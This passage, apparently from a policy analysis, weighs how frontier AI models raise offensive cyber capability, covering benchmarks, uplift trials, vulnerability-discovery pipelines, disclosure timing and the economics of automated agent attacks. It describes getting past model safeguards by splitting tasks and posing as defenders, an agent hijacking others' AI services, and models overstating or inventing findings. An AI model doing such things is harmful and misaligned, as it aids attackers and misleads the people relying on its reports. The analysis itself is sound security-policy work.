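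Some outside evidence supports the size of the jump. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, with length measured in human expert time. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

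In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it is unclear whether these results mark a new, faster trend.

The longest tasks can no longer distinguish between the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task to keep the scores comparable, but this understates what the models can do. A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, is consistent with these results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*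 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

At 4.7 months per doubling, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year, while a stored exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch. An estimate of how many attackers a tool would add could therefore stay roughly valid for years, but an estimate for AI models may be out of date by the next release.

### Trials with human participants

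None of these scores measures uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a tool or model than with what they had before. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people working with and without AI. AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) covers 157 participants of different skill levels, half of whom had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

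The participants attempted three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI, and the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with more technical skill. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain, so AI seems to have helped them get started more than carry out the attack. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused by a model.

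The trial is weak evidence against uplift. If nearly everyone fails a task, a modest gain from AI cannot show up in completion rates, so the result shows only that the help was not enough. The larger gain for novices is consistent with the idea that AI narrows skill gaps, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited.

The participants also used the models as chatbots, so the help was mostly advice and they had to carry out the steps themselves. In a follow-up (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

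The follow-up included no novices, so it shows what a novice could have obtained from the agent, not what novices would do with it. The models were newer as well as more autonomous, so it is impossible to say which change mattered more. Opus 4.6 almost never managed to exploit Firefox, yet it solved challenges that nearly all the human participants had failed. The ability to carry an attack through can therefore spread to novices well before the ability to write the hardest exploits.

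Evidence from hacking competitions is divided on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 people at one event. Some participants with little competition skill but extensive AI experience achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate competition skill and little AI experience solved few challenges. Hack The Box, a security training company, found that experts gained more in a study of 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

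Neither study assigned AI at random, so the teams that used agents may have differed in other ways. The two results are also compatible if using an agent is a skill, since the 41 participants did well when they had it and Hack The Box's rookies may have lacked it. A novice would then no longer need to understand Windows memory but would need to know how to direct an agent and notice when it goes wrong, so some of the old barrier would remain. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges from simple prompts, which suggests this barrier is already low for easy targets.

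### Whether skill was ever the limit

Criminals were selling hacking skill to unskilled customers long before language models existed. An exploit kit is a set of exploits that its makers rent out and keep up to date. The customer only has to steer people to a web page, where the kit checks each visitor's browser and tries a suitable exploit. Blackhole, one of the best-known kits, spread widely from 2010 until Russian police arrested its author in 2013. Kits raised N without teaching their users anything, so tools and models differ only in degree.

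Exploit kits packaged only one kind of attack, on browsers and their plug-ins, and depended on a few skilled people to replace exploits that stopped working. When those people went to prison, the customers could not continue on their own. A general-purpose AI model can write replacement exploits and also help with the rest of the attack once the first machine is compromised.

Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams raise a different doubt in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022). They observe that writing a new exploit takes a lot of work, while reusing an existing one takes almost none. Someone who attacks large numbers of computers therefore has little reason to write a new exploit while the old one still works on enough of them. Their model predicts that such attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and adopt new ones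 slowly. Records of mass attacks supported these predictions.

If they are right, many attackers who could do more choose not to, and raising N might change little because a model that makes people more capable would not give them a motive. The British National Cyber Security Centre's annual report seems to support this. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, do not require an exploit. The other two, attacks on public-facing applications and on remote services, often do, so the figure does not show that exploits are unimportant.

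The theory of the work-averse attacker also gives a reason to expect more attacks as models improve, because attackers in the theory avoid new exploits due to the initial cost, which a model reduces. For example, if each additional victim is worth $50 and an exploit costs $20,000 of skilled labour, an attacker needs 400 additional victims to break even. If a model can write the exploit for $500, the attacker needs only ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why attackers' past reluctance to develop new exploits is a poor guide to what they will do when exploits cost less. The theory gives less reason to expect more attacks from those whose profits depend on something else, such as laundering money or negotiating ransoms.

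Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda make a related objection to benchmark evidence in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). They argue that a score shows what a model can do, while risk also depends on whether attackers adopt it and how much damage it lets them do. They found that models used as hacking assistants usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and judged the risk to be moderate. The accuracy finding is out of date, but the objection still holds because even Zero Energy had nobody defending it.

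One way to bridge the gap is to estimate each part of the formula separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does this for AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they cause. It starts from a baseline with little or no AI and uses benchmark scores as evidence of how far each factor rises. For one scenario, security experts supplied the estimates. The results therefore depend on the experts' judgment about what a score means for real attackers, where Lukošiūtė and Swanda think the evidence is weakest.

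Data on actual misuse could improve those judgments. Anthropic analysed people who misused its models and found that the techniques they asked for distinguished the most dangerous users. It expects the software these users build around the model to link the stages of an attack to become the better indicator. This suggests skilled attackers will keep an advantage over novices for some time, even if both use the same model.

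### Published techniques as training data

General models also affect the older practice of publishing tools and techniques, because developers train these models on text from the internet. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's adversary simulation team, writes that sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, but that he is not sure this will last. Six years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a technique had to set up a test system, work through failures and practice, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell thinks a model trained on the same write-up can now do much of this work, and he expects researchers to share their most advanced techniques in private groups.

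He offers no data, but the argument affects how to weigh a release. Shevlane and Dafoe advise weighing each form of publication separately because each helps different people. If a model can turn a description into working code, a write-up helps nearly everyone the code would have helped. Security researchers who compromise by publishing a description and withholding the exploit would then be withholding less than they think.

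It is unclear how much models depend on such write-ups. Carlini and colleagues warn that tests on known flaws make it hard to tell new ability from a remembered solution. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model tested that could exploit the flaws behind all 12, stealing $35 million in simulation, so it was not simply repeating published exploits for them. It could still have learned the general methods from earlier write-ups.

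One result from ExploitBench is harder to attribute to published work. For one flaw in V8, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark, had discussed privately with the writer of an earlier exploit. They had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique. If models can devise such techniques themselves, withholding a write-up delays attackers less than Fussell hopes.

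Private sharing also has drawbacks. Fussell concedes that newcomers would find it harder to learn and that security companies would need other sources for the detection signatures they now write from public research. Defenders' models would lose the same training data as attackers' models. Keeping a write-up out of training data also does not stop attackers' models from using it if it is still on the web, because an agent can read the page during an attack.

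Waiting longer before publishing would avoid some of these harms. In the past, attackers who read about a flaw after Project Zero's 30-day wait still needed time to turn the description into an exploit. If models cut that time to hours, researchers would have to wait more than 30 days to give defenders as long as before.

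## Known flaws compared with flaws nobody has found

When a new version of Metasploit comes out, anyone can go through its list of exploits and ask whether criminals already use each one. This is not possible for a model that searches for flaws, because what it adds to the flaws attackers already know about depends on the software people later use it on, some of which does not exist yet.

### Two meanings of "attackers already have it"

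The claim was plausible for Metasploit because its exploits are usually based on a published advisory, a patch or a captured attack, so other people know about the flaw before the exploit joins the collection. Often a patch already exists. Before disclosure, the claim held only partly. In Bilge and Dumitras's study of 18 zero-days, a few attackers had working exploits for months while everyone else had none.

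Applied to a model, the claim could mean that attackers have an equally good model, or that they already know the flaws the model will find. Attackers with an equally good model would still have to choose the right program, pay for the search and find the same flaw. OpenBSD's source code was public for all 27 years that its flaw existed, and nobody is known to have found the flaw before Mythos Preview did.

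A model that can find unknown flaws does not automatically favor attackers, because the software's maker can use it to find and repair a flaw before any attack. That is impossible once criminals are using the flaw. Who searches first therefore matters much more for a model than for a collection of known exploits.

### What the models have found

Outsiders have confirmed some parts of the published results and not others.

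| Model and target | Flaws reported | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 22 in two weeks | Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | OpenBSD patched the 27-year-old flaw |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 previously unknown flaws | Mozilla rated them high severity and has fixed many |
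| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel | 948 flaws with working exploits, 588 of them previously unknown | Maintainers had patched 61 when the ten-day exercise ended |

The Firefox results have the best outside support, because Mozilla decides how severe a flaw is and has to ship the fix. Anthropic calculates that the 14 serious flaws Opus 4.6 found equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Several generations of models had already searched Firefox before OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber on it. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer quoted by Help Net Security, confirmed that the new model still found serious flaws. Mozilla is an early user of GPT-6 Cyber, so his praise should count for somewhat less, but Mozilla's severity ratings and fixes do not depend on his opinion.

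Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The team could not yet describe thousands of flaws, so it offers an indirect check. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But the team sends the most severe findings to contractors first, so the agreement rate may not hold for the rest.

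For Linux, OpenAI built a chain of agents, which OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* presents as one pipeline from discovery to patch. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), it worked as follows:

1. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of the code.
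2. Analyst agents read those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Triage agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724.
4. Exploit agents attacked the most promising of these on machines with standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits, which traced back to 948 distinct flaws.

Each exploit gives someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 per flaw. Shao (2026) gives the 588 figure in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, and like the other Linux totals it comes from OpenAI. Still, a working exploit is better evidence than a severity rating, because a test can show whether it takes control of a machine. It is harder to tell which flaw the exploit used. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers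 found that 20 had reached full control through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then added a separate check.

### Fuzzers as the closest precedent

When AFL came out, nobody could have listed the flaws it would find, so attackers cannot already have known all of them. If "attackers already have it" were the only good reason to release a tool, releasing AFL would have been a mistake, and few security practitioners think it was. Unlike Metasploit, AFL therefore supports openness even when a tool could give attackers something new.

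Anthropic bases its forecast that language models will eventually favor defenders on the history of fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues concede that the first fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared. Yet the fuzzer AFL became a standard part of defensive work, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service now runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects. They warn that careless releases of language models could give attackers the early advantage.

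Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has applied similar reasoning to models that anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), he, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues assessed how much risk such models add beyond existing tools. They judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be small, partly because software maintainers can search their own code with the same models. They were writing about much weaker models, so only their argument about defenders still holds.

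Michał Zalewski (lcamtuf), who wrote the fuzzer AFL, guesses in the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026) that automated tools already account for 80 or 90 percent of the browser flaws that people find and fix. He considers language models a fundamental shift rather than a repeat of fuzzing. But he thinks flaw-finding stays symmetrical between attackers and defenders, because Google, Apple and Microsoft can run whatever tool an attacker runs. If zero-days become easier to find, these companies can search harder until they are back where they were.

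The symmetry is most convincing for companies of that size. Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016, three years after AFL appeared, and small projects depended on someone else to pay for the computers. Zalewski describes money as only part of the difficulty. Engineers had to prepare each program for fuzzing and connect the fuzzer in the right place, and volunteer maintainers wanted results in their preferred form. A model can take over much of the preparation, but Zalewski doubts that it can take over the dealings with maintainers.

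### What fuzzers miss

Fuzzers struggle to find flaws that only a very unusual input triggers. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block. Every entry in the table starts at 65,535, which means that no slice owns the block yet. The slice counter has no upper limit, so if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. The program then treats an unowned position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes to memory it should not.

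Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that alters real videos at random is very unlikely to produce a frame with 65,536. AFL's preference for inputs that reach new code probably helps little, because a frame with 2,000 slices runs much the same code as one with 1,000. Someone reading the code, however, can see that the counter and the table do not match. The vulnerability dates from 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it. It was not serious, though, as Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

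Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that engineers used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox and found many unknown flaws that took complex reasoning across several cooperating processes. They built the system on top of their existing fuzzing setup. Their earlier trials with language models had produced too many false alarms to be useful, but this problem went away once the agents could write and run test cases to check suspected flaws. The best results therefore came from combining the models' analysis with testing.

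Zalewski says, however, that in what he had seen by June, the models found the same kinds of flaw in the same kinds of place as older methods, only at a larger scale. The FFmpeg flaw, an ordinary memory error in a place fuzzers seldom reach, fits this description.

### From a crash to an exploit

Fuzzers also leave more of the work to people than models do. A fuzzer reports that a program crashed, and somebody then has to work out why and whether an attacker could use the crash. One of the podcast's hosts described large collections of crashes that nobody has sorted. A colleague of his once needed a flaw in a particular part of the Linux kernel, looked through the crashes a kernel fuzzer had recorded, and quickly found some that worked on their own system. It remained unknown whether an attacker could have done more than crash the machine.

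The gap between a crash and an exploit used to help defenders. Zalewski points out that open-source developers do not necessarily need an exploit. They want a crash they can repeat, which is usually enough to find and fix the mistake. An attacker with the same crash still had days or weeks of expert work to do, with a fair chance of failing. The same fuzzer output was therefore more useful to developers than to criminals. This may be an important reason why fuzzers turned out well, and it depended on exploits being hard to write.

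Carlini and colleagues measured how much of this protection remains. They ran their models once from each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 produced around 250 crashes on the two lowest levels and one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest levels, and on ten fully patched programs it reached the highest level, complete control over what the program does next. Because the OSS-Fuzz collection was built for fuzzing, these ten cases are examples of flaws that fuzzers had missed.

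Exploits also help defenders. OpenAI's pipeline produced far more possible flaws than its researchers could check by hand, and a working exploit showed which ones maintainers should look at first. Sorting is hard for a project with few volunteers. But an exploit helps an attacker more, because it provides a working attack and only saves the maintainer some sorting. The precedent of fuzzers is therefore weaker here than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

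### Whether someone else would have found the flaw

Finding and fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla pointed out that publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack everyone who has not installed it. If the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden forever, the repair does only harm. Rescorla looked in records of published flaws for evidence that programs run out of flaws as people find more of them, but found none that was clear. If the supply is very large, two people searching separately will rarely find the same flaw, so looking for flaws may not be worth the trouble.

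In effect, he argues that fixing a flaw pays if p × S is greater than D, where p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own, S is the losses if they had used it secretly, and D is the losses from attacks after disclosure plus the cost of patching. With invented figures of $10 million for S and $1.5 million for D, fixing the flaw pays when p is above 15%.

Two studies from 2017 produced estimates of p that differ by a factor of about three. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in browsers and the Android operating system, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently by at least two people within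 a year.

Some of the difference comes from what each team could observe. RAND's method misses anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet about it, so its 5.7% is a minimum. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports to software makers, and bounty hunters tend to search the same popular programs with similar tools. Attackers and defenders may find the same flaws less often than bounty hunters do.

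In the invented example, how soon the repair becomes worthwhile depends on which estimate is used. At 5.7% a year, p passes the 15% break-even point only in the third year. At 15% to 20% a year, it does so in about a year or less.

### Overlap between AI users in 2026

Language models could greatly raise the chance that two parties independently find the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to concentrate on a different file, partly so that the copies would not find the same bug hundreds of times. People who use the same model on the same code without coordinating, including attackers, should therefore often find the same flaws.

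The largest sample so far comes from OpenAI's search of Linux. If 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, the other 360, or 38%, were already known. In another count reported by Help Net Security, maintainers had patched 61 flaws by the end of the exercise, 43 had patches on the way and 299 were under public discussion, for a total of 403, or 43%. The larger count may include flaws that OpenAI itself had just reported, since the company was sending its findings to maintainers.

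Neither percentage is comparable with the 2017 estimates, which are rates per year. Both percentages are snapshots of one program at a time when many people were searching it with AI. Some of the 360 may come from OpenAI's own earlier searches, in which case they only show one company finding the same flaws again. The 360 could also be too low, because a flaw that an intelligence agency holds in secret counts as previously unknown.

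The overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. If OpenAI's search were independent of everyone else's, the 38% of its finds that others already had would imply that others had found about 38% of all kernel flaws of this kind. In practice everybody finds the easy flaws first, so the true share is probably lower and more flaws remain. There are signs that other old software also still holds many flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's security program had also found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, in a different part of the system from the one Mythos Preview had made famous.

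A searcher with a weaker model would miss many of these flaws. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 Linux flaws at a cost of $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. Three months later, the new model produced exploits for 948 at a little more than twice the cost. Likewise, GPT-6 Cyber found its 81 Firefox flaws after other models had already searched the code. So p is probably high when attackers have a model as good as the defenders', and lower while they do not.

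Some maintainers already act as if p were high, or are tempted to. When someone privately reports a serious Linux flaw, the developers often prepare patches under an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote in April that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports his comment alongside the case of Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw under embargo until May 12. On May 7, a developer who didn't know about the embargo published a closely related flaw, and the finder of Dirty Frag had to disclose it before the patches were ready.

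Dirty Frag supports Stanley's argument less than it seems to. The developer said that he had used no AI and had spotted the problem in a change to the public source code. Attackers have always been able to do this with open-source software, and embargoes mainly need to guard against visible repairs. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, objected to a different part of Stanley's argument, the worry that using a model on a secret flaw might reveal it to the model's other users, because embargoes last at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model. His objection doesn't resolve the main worry, because two people can get the same flaw from a model that didn't learn of it from either of them.

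### What more rediscovery changes

If rediscovery becomes common, Rescorla's doubt becomes much weaker. Attackers would soon have found many of the flaws that defenders fix, so each repair prevents more harm. This is a reason to give defenders capable models early, since a flaw they have patched is of little use to an attacker who finds it a year later with an equally good model.

The same change makes secret flaws less valuable to keep. Governments hold back some zero-days for espionage because they think nobody else is likely to find them. Of 100 such flaws, about 79 would still be unknown to the public after four years at RAND's rate, but only 41 if others found a fifth of the remaining flaws each year. Agencies would then leave their own countries' computers exposed more often than they assumed, because others would find the flaws they had kept secret. Criminals would have a reason to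 use a zero-day quickly, before somebody fixed it, so attacks might come sooner even if the supply of flaws stayed the same.

If rediscovery stays rare, each new user of a model finds mostly different flaws. Defenders then cannot fix the particular flaws that an attacker will find, and a wide release gives attackers more flaws to exploit, which earlier repairs do little to offset. The argument for open release from the history of fuzzers therefore assumes that attackers and defenders find roughly the same flaws. The Linux overlap gives that assumption some support, but it is weak evidence about obscure programs that no defender is searching.

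### Whether attackers are short of zero-days

This matters less if attackers have no use for more zero-days, as Saxe infers from the absence of a surge in breaches. He expected the objection that many break-ins go unnoticed, and argued that intruders who stay in a network long enough to achieve anything sometimes get caught, so a real surge would lead to more discovered cases.

Zalewski reaches a similar view from the history of ransomware. He says Bitcoin changed corporate security more than anything else in the past 15 years. Ransomware had been a small business because criminals could collect only as much as they could move through services such as Western Union, and cryptocurrency removed that limit. He also says most companies fall to attacks that need no zero-day, so five times as many zero-days would not change much. One of the podcast's hosts said that before AI, demand, not supply,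 limited the use of zero-days.

Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec writes in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that attackers get into these companies through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed equipment and flaws the companies should have patched long ago. Software has always contained far more flaws than anyone exploits. The ones that matter, he writes, are those an attacker can reach on the way to a real target "at a cost attackers are willing to pay".

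The disagreement is about that condition, because the cost has changed. Hacking contests have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for one Linux exploit of the kind that OpenAI's agents produced for $1,279. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output, and because contest prizes are not the prices criminals pay. Even so, demand for exploits may grow if the price falls from $20,000 to a tenth of that. Zalewski acknowledges that models lower the bar and may make zero-days cheaper to buy, but he expects the makers of popular software to respond by fixing more flaws.

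The Linux flaws also show why reachability alone does not determine how dangerous a flaw is. An attacker needs an account on the machine before using any of the 948. Phishing and stolen passwords, both on Elze's list, supply such accounts, even though most of the flaws might look harmless by his test. He also expects faster exploit writing to make the next step, from a foothold to control, more dangerous. OpenAI advises people to treat an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches as equivalent to full control, at least when the attacker has ample resources. The new flaws would then increase the harm from ordinary break-ins without causing more of them, so a count of breaches would not show the difference.

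One of the podcast's hosts disagreed with Zalewski more directly. The host argued that SQL injection, a way of inserting database commands through a web form, became a leading way into company networks within months of researchers publicizing it. The supply of flaws mattered a great deal then, and the host thought models could make it matter that much again by making it quick to test ideas that few experts had time for. Zalewski replied that he had seen no new type of flaw from the models so far and that companies now have better tools for eliminating a whole type at once.

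Newer figures are some evidence against the claim that nothing has changed. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, ENTER.CO reported. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the number of vulnerabilities under attack rose similarly. If attackers had no use for more flaws, that number should have stayed about level while disclosures doubled. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned in November that AI tools had almost certainly increased the discovery of zero-days.

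Saxe and Elze can still account for these figures. A newly disclosed flaw is an n-day, and Elze predicted in April that n-days would become more dangerous. Attackers may also be using twice as many flaws to break into the same number of companies, switching to another whenever a patch closes one. Break-ins at organizations that had installed every available patch would be a better test, since n-days could not explain a rise there.

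## Single attacks compared with many run automatically

Criminals have time to attack only so many companies, which limits v, the number of attempts per attacker in the formula for yearly harm. Releasing a tool like Mimikatz raises v only a little, because someone still has to carry out each intrusion. AI agents can raise v much more, because one person can start hundreds of them and leave them running.

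### What earlier tools already did at scale

Mass attacks are much older than language models. SATAN checked all the computers on a network in one run. The WannaCry worm spread from one Windows machine to the next without anyone choosing its victims, and the Blackhole exploit kit automatically attacked each visitor to a web page. AI would have added little to v if v counted only the machines a program reaches.

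These programs repeated one fixed action or picked from a short list. WannaCry's exploit relied on a single file-sharing flaw, so it generally failed against machines without that flaw. Attackers made up for such failures by trying many machines, and some still do. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for a flaw called React2Shell and exploited more than 900, fewer than one in a thousand. The operator used AI agents to help run the campaign, but it mostly tried the same thing everywhere, as older attacks did.

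An agent can make separate decisions at each target. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, describes a hacker who used agents to attack online shops in September 2026 with fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel and noticed a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. A scanner could have done this only if its author had anticipated each of those steps.

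The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, or about one in 12. The contrast with React2Shell exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because most of the millions of scanned machines probably did not run the affected software. But the hacker did not need a flaw that all the shops shared.

### Attacker scarcity

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for an assumption behind most companies' defenses. Sophisticated intrusions take rare expertise and a lot of time, so few organizations face one at any moment. In Irregular's example, a software company with 50 employees runs little risk of an expert intrusion, even if its defenses are poor, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets.

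Attackers' limited working hours protect defenders. For example, an expert who works 2,000 hours a year and spends 20 hours on each intrusion can attempt at most 100 a year. If AI agents do the work and the expert spends ten minutes supervising each attempt, the limit rises to 12,000.

These numbers are invented, but ten minutes is realistic for at least one stage of an attack. In an example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's model, Claude, spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building and using an exploit for it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could supervise 24 such attempts at once.

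Irregular argues that agents can have this effect without running a whole intrusion. If they reliably do the steps that used to need a specialist, an attacker no longer needs one. Attackers can then go after smaller organizations and try more of a large organization's systems. Irregular gives no cost figures, so its article does not show how small a target could be and still be worth attacking.

### When a small target becomes worth attacking

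Zhuo, Ding and colleagues supply the missing economics. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that agents do not have to be expert hackers to be effective attackers. Criminals already accept repeated failure when each attempt is cheap. An attempt pays, on average, if

s × T > c

where s is the chance of success, T is what the criminal takes from a successful attack, and c is the cost of an attempt. T is usually smaller than the victim's loss, L, because the victim also pays for repairs and lost business.

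The numbers in this example are invented. A small company would lose $20,000 in a successful attack, and the criminal would take $5,000 of it.

| | Human expert | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $2,000 | $50 |
| Success rate | 30% | 5% |
| Average takings per attempt | $1,500 | $250 |
| Average profit per attempt | −$500 | $200 |
| Smallest victim loss at which an attack pays | About $26,700 | $4,000 |

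The expert is six times as likely as the agent to succeed, but would lose money attacking this company and so leaves it alone. The agent makes a profit. If there were 1,000 companies of the same size, agents would attack all of them for $50,000, break into 50 and take $250,000, and the victims would lose $1 million. These companies lost nothing to this kind of attack before agents.

The online-shop campaign provides real figures for c and s. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who watched it happen, estimated that the agents used about $5,000 worth of computing, or $50 per break-in. That is about $4 per attempt, with a success rate of about 8%. Both figures are better for the attacker than the invented ones.

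The hacker's takings are unknown, though, and Reuters could not determine how much data they stole. Deere, a farm equipment maker, saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, a home appliance maker, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. If one break-in in 50 produced any income, each one that did would have cost $2,500, and many small targets would not be worth attacking.

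Some attackers do not even pay for computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that searched for other people's poorly protected AI services and ran its own reasoning on them, so the owners paid. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec captured these instructions with a decoy service that did not execute the attacker's tools, so they show what the operators intended, not what the agent achieved. However, Google's incident responders have seen victims of computing theft receive fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

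Bowley (April 2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a human expert could do one of AISI's simulated intrusions more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. This was a fair criticism, because the model often failed and its failed attempts still cost money. Price has since become a weaker objection. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 for the harder Zero Energy network, an amount that would probably buy an hour or two of a consultant's time.

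### Intrusions that agents have carried out

Anthropic disclosed an early and detailed case in November 2025, an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators entered a target, and software they had built around Claude divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests.

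Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from looking to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second.

The group attacked about 30 organizations and got into "a handful". Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

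The group relied overwhelmingly on public tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The code it wrote mostly connected these tools to the model. This supports part of the old argument, because the tools gave the group nothing that others lacked. But Claude did the work of running them, which had previously taken a team of people.

The case is better evidence that automation saved labour than that it increased the scale of attacks, because a well-funded state group could have attacked 30 organizations by hand. Anthropic saw only what happened through its own service and did not name the victims, so outsiders can verify little of its account.

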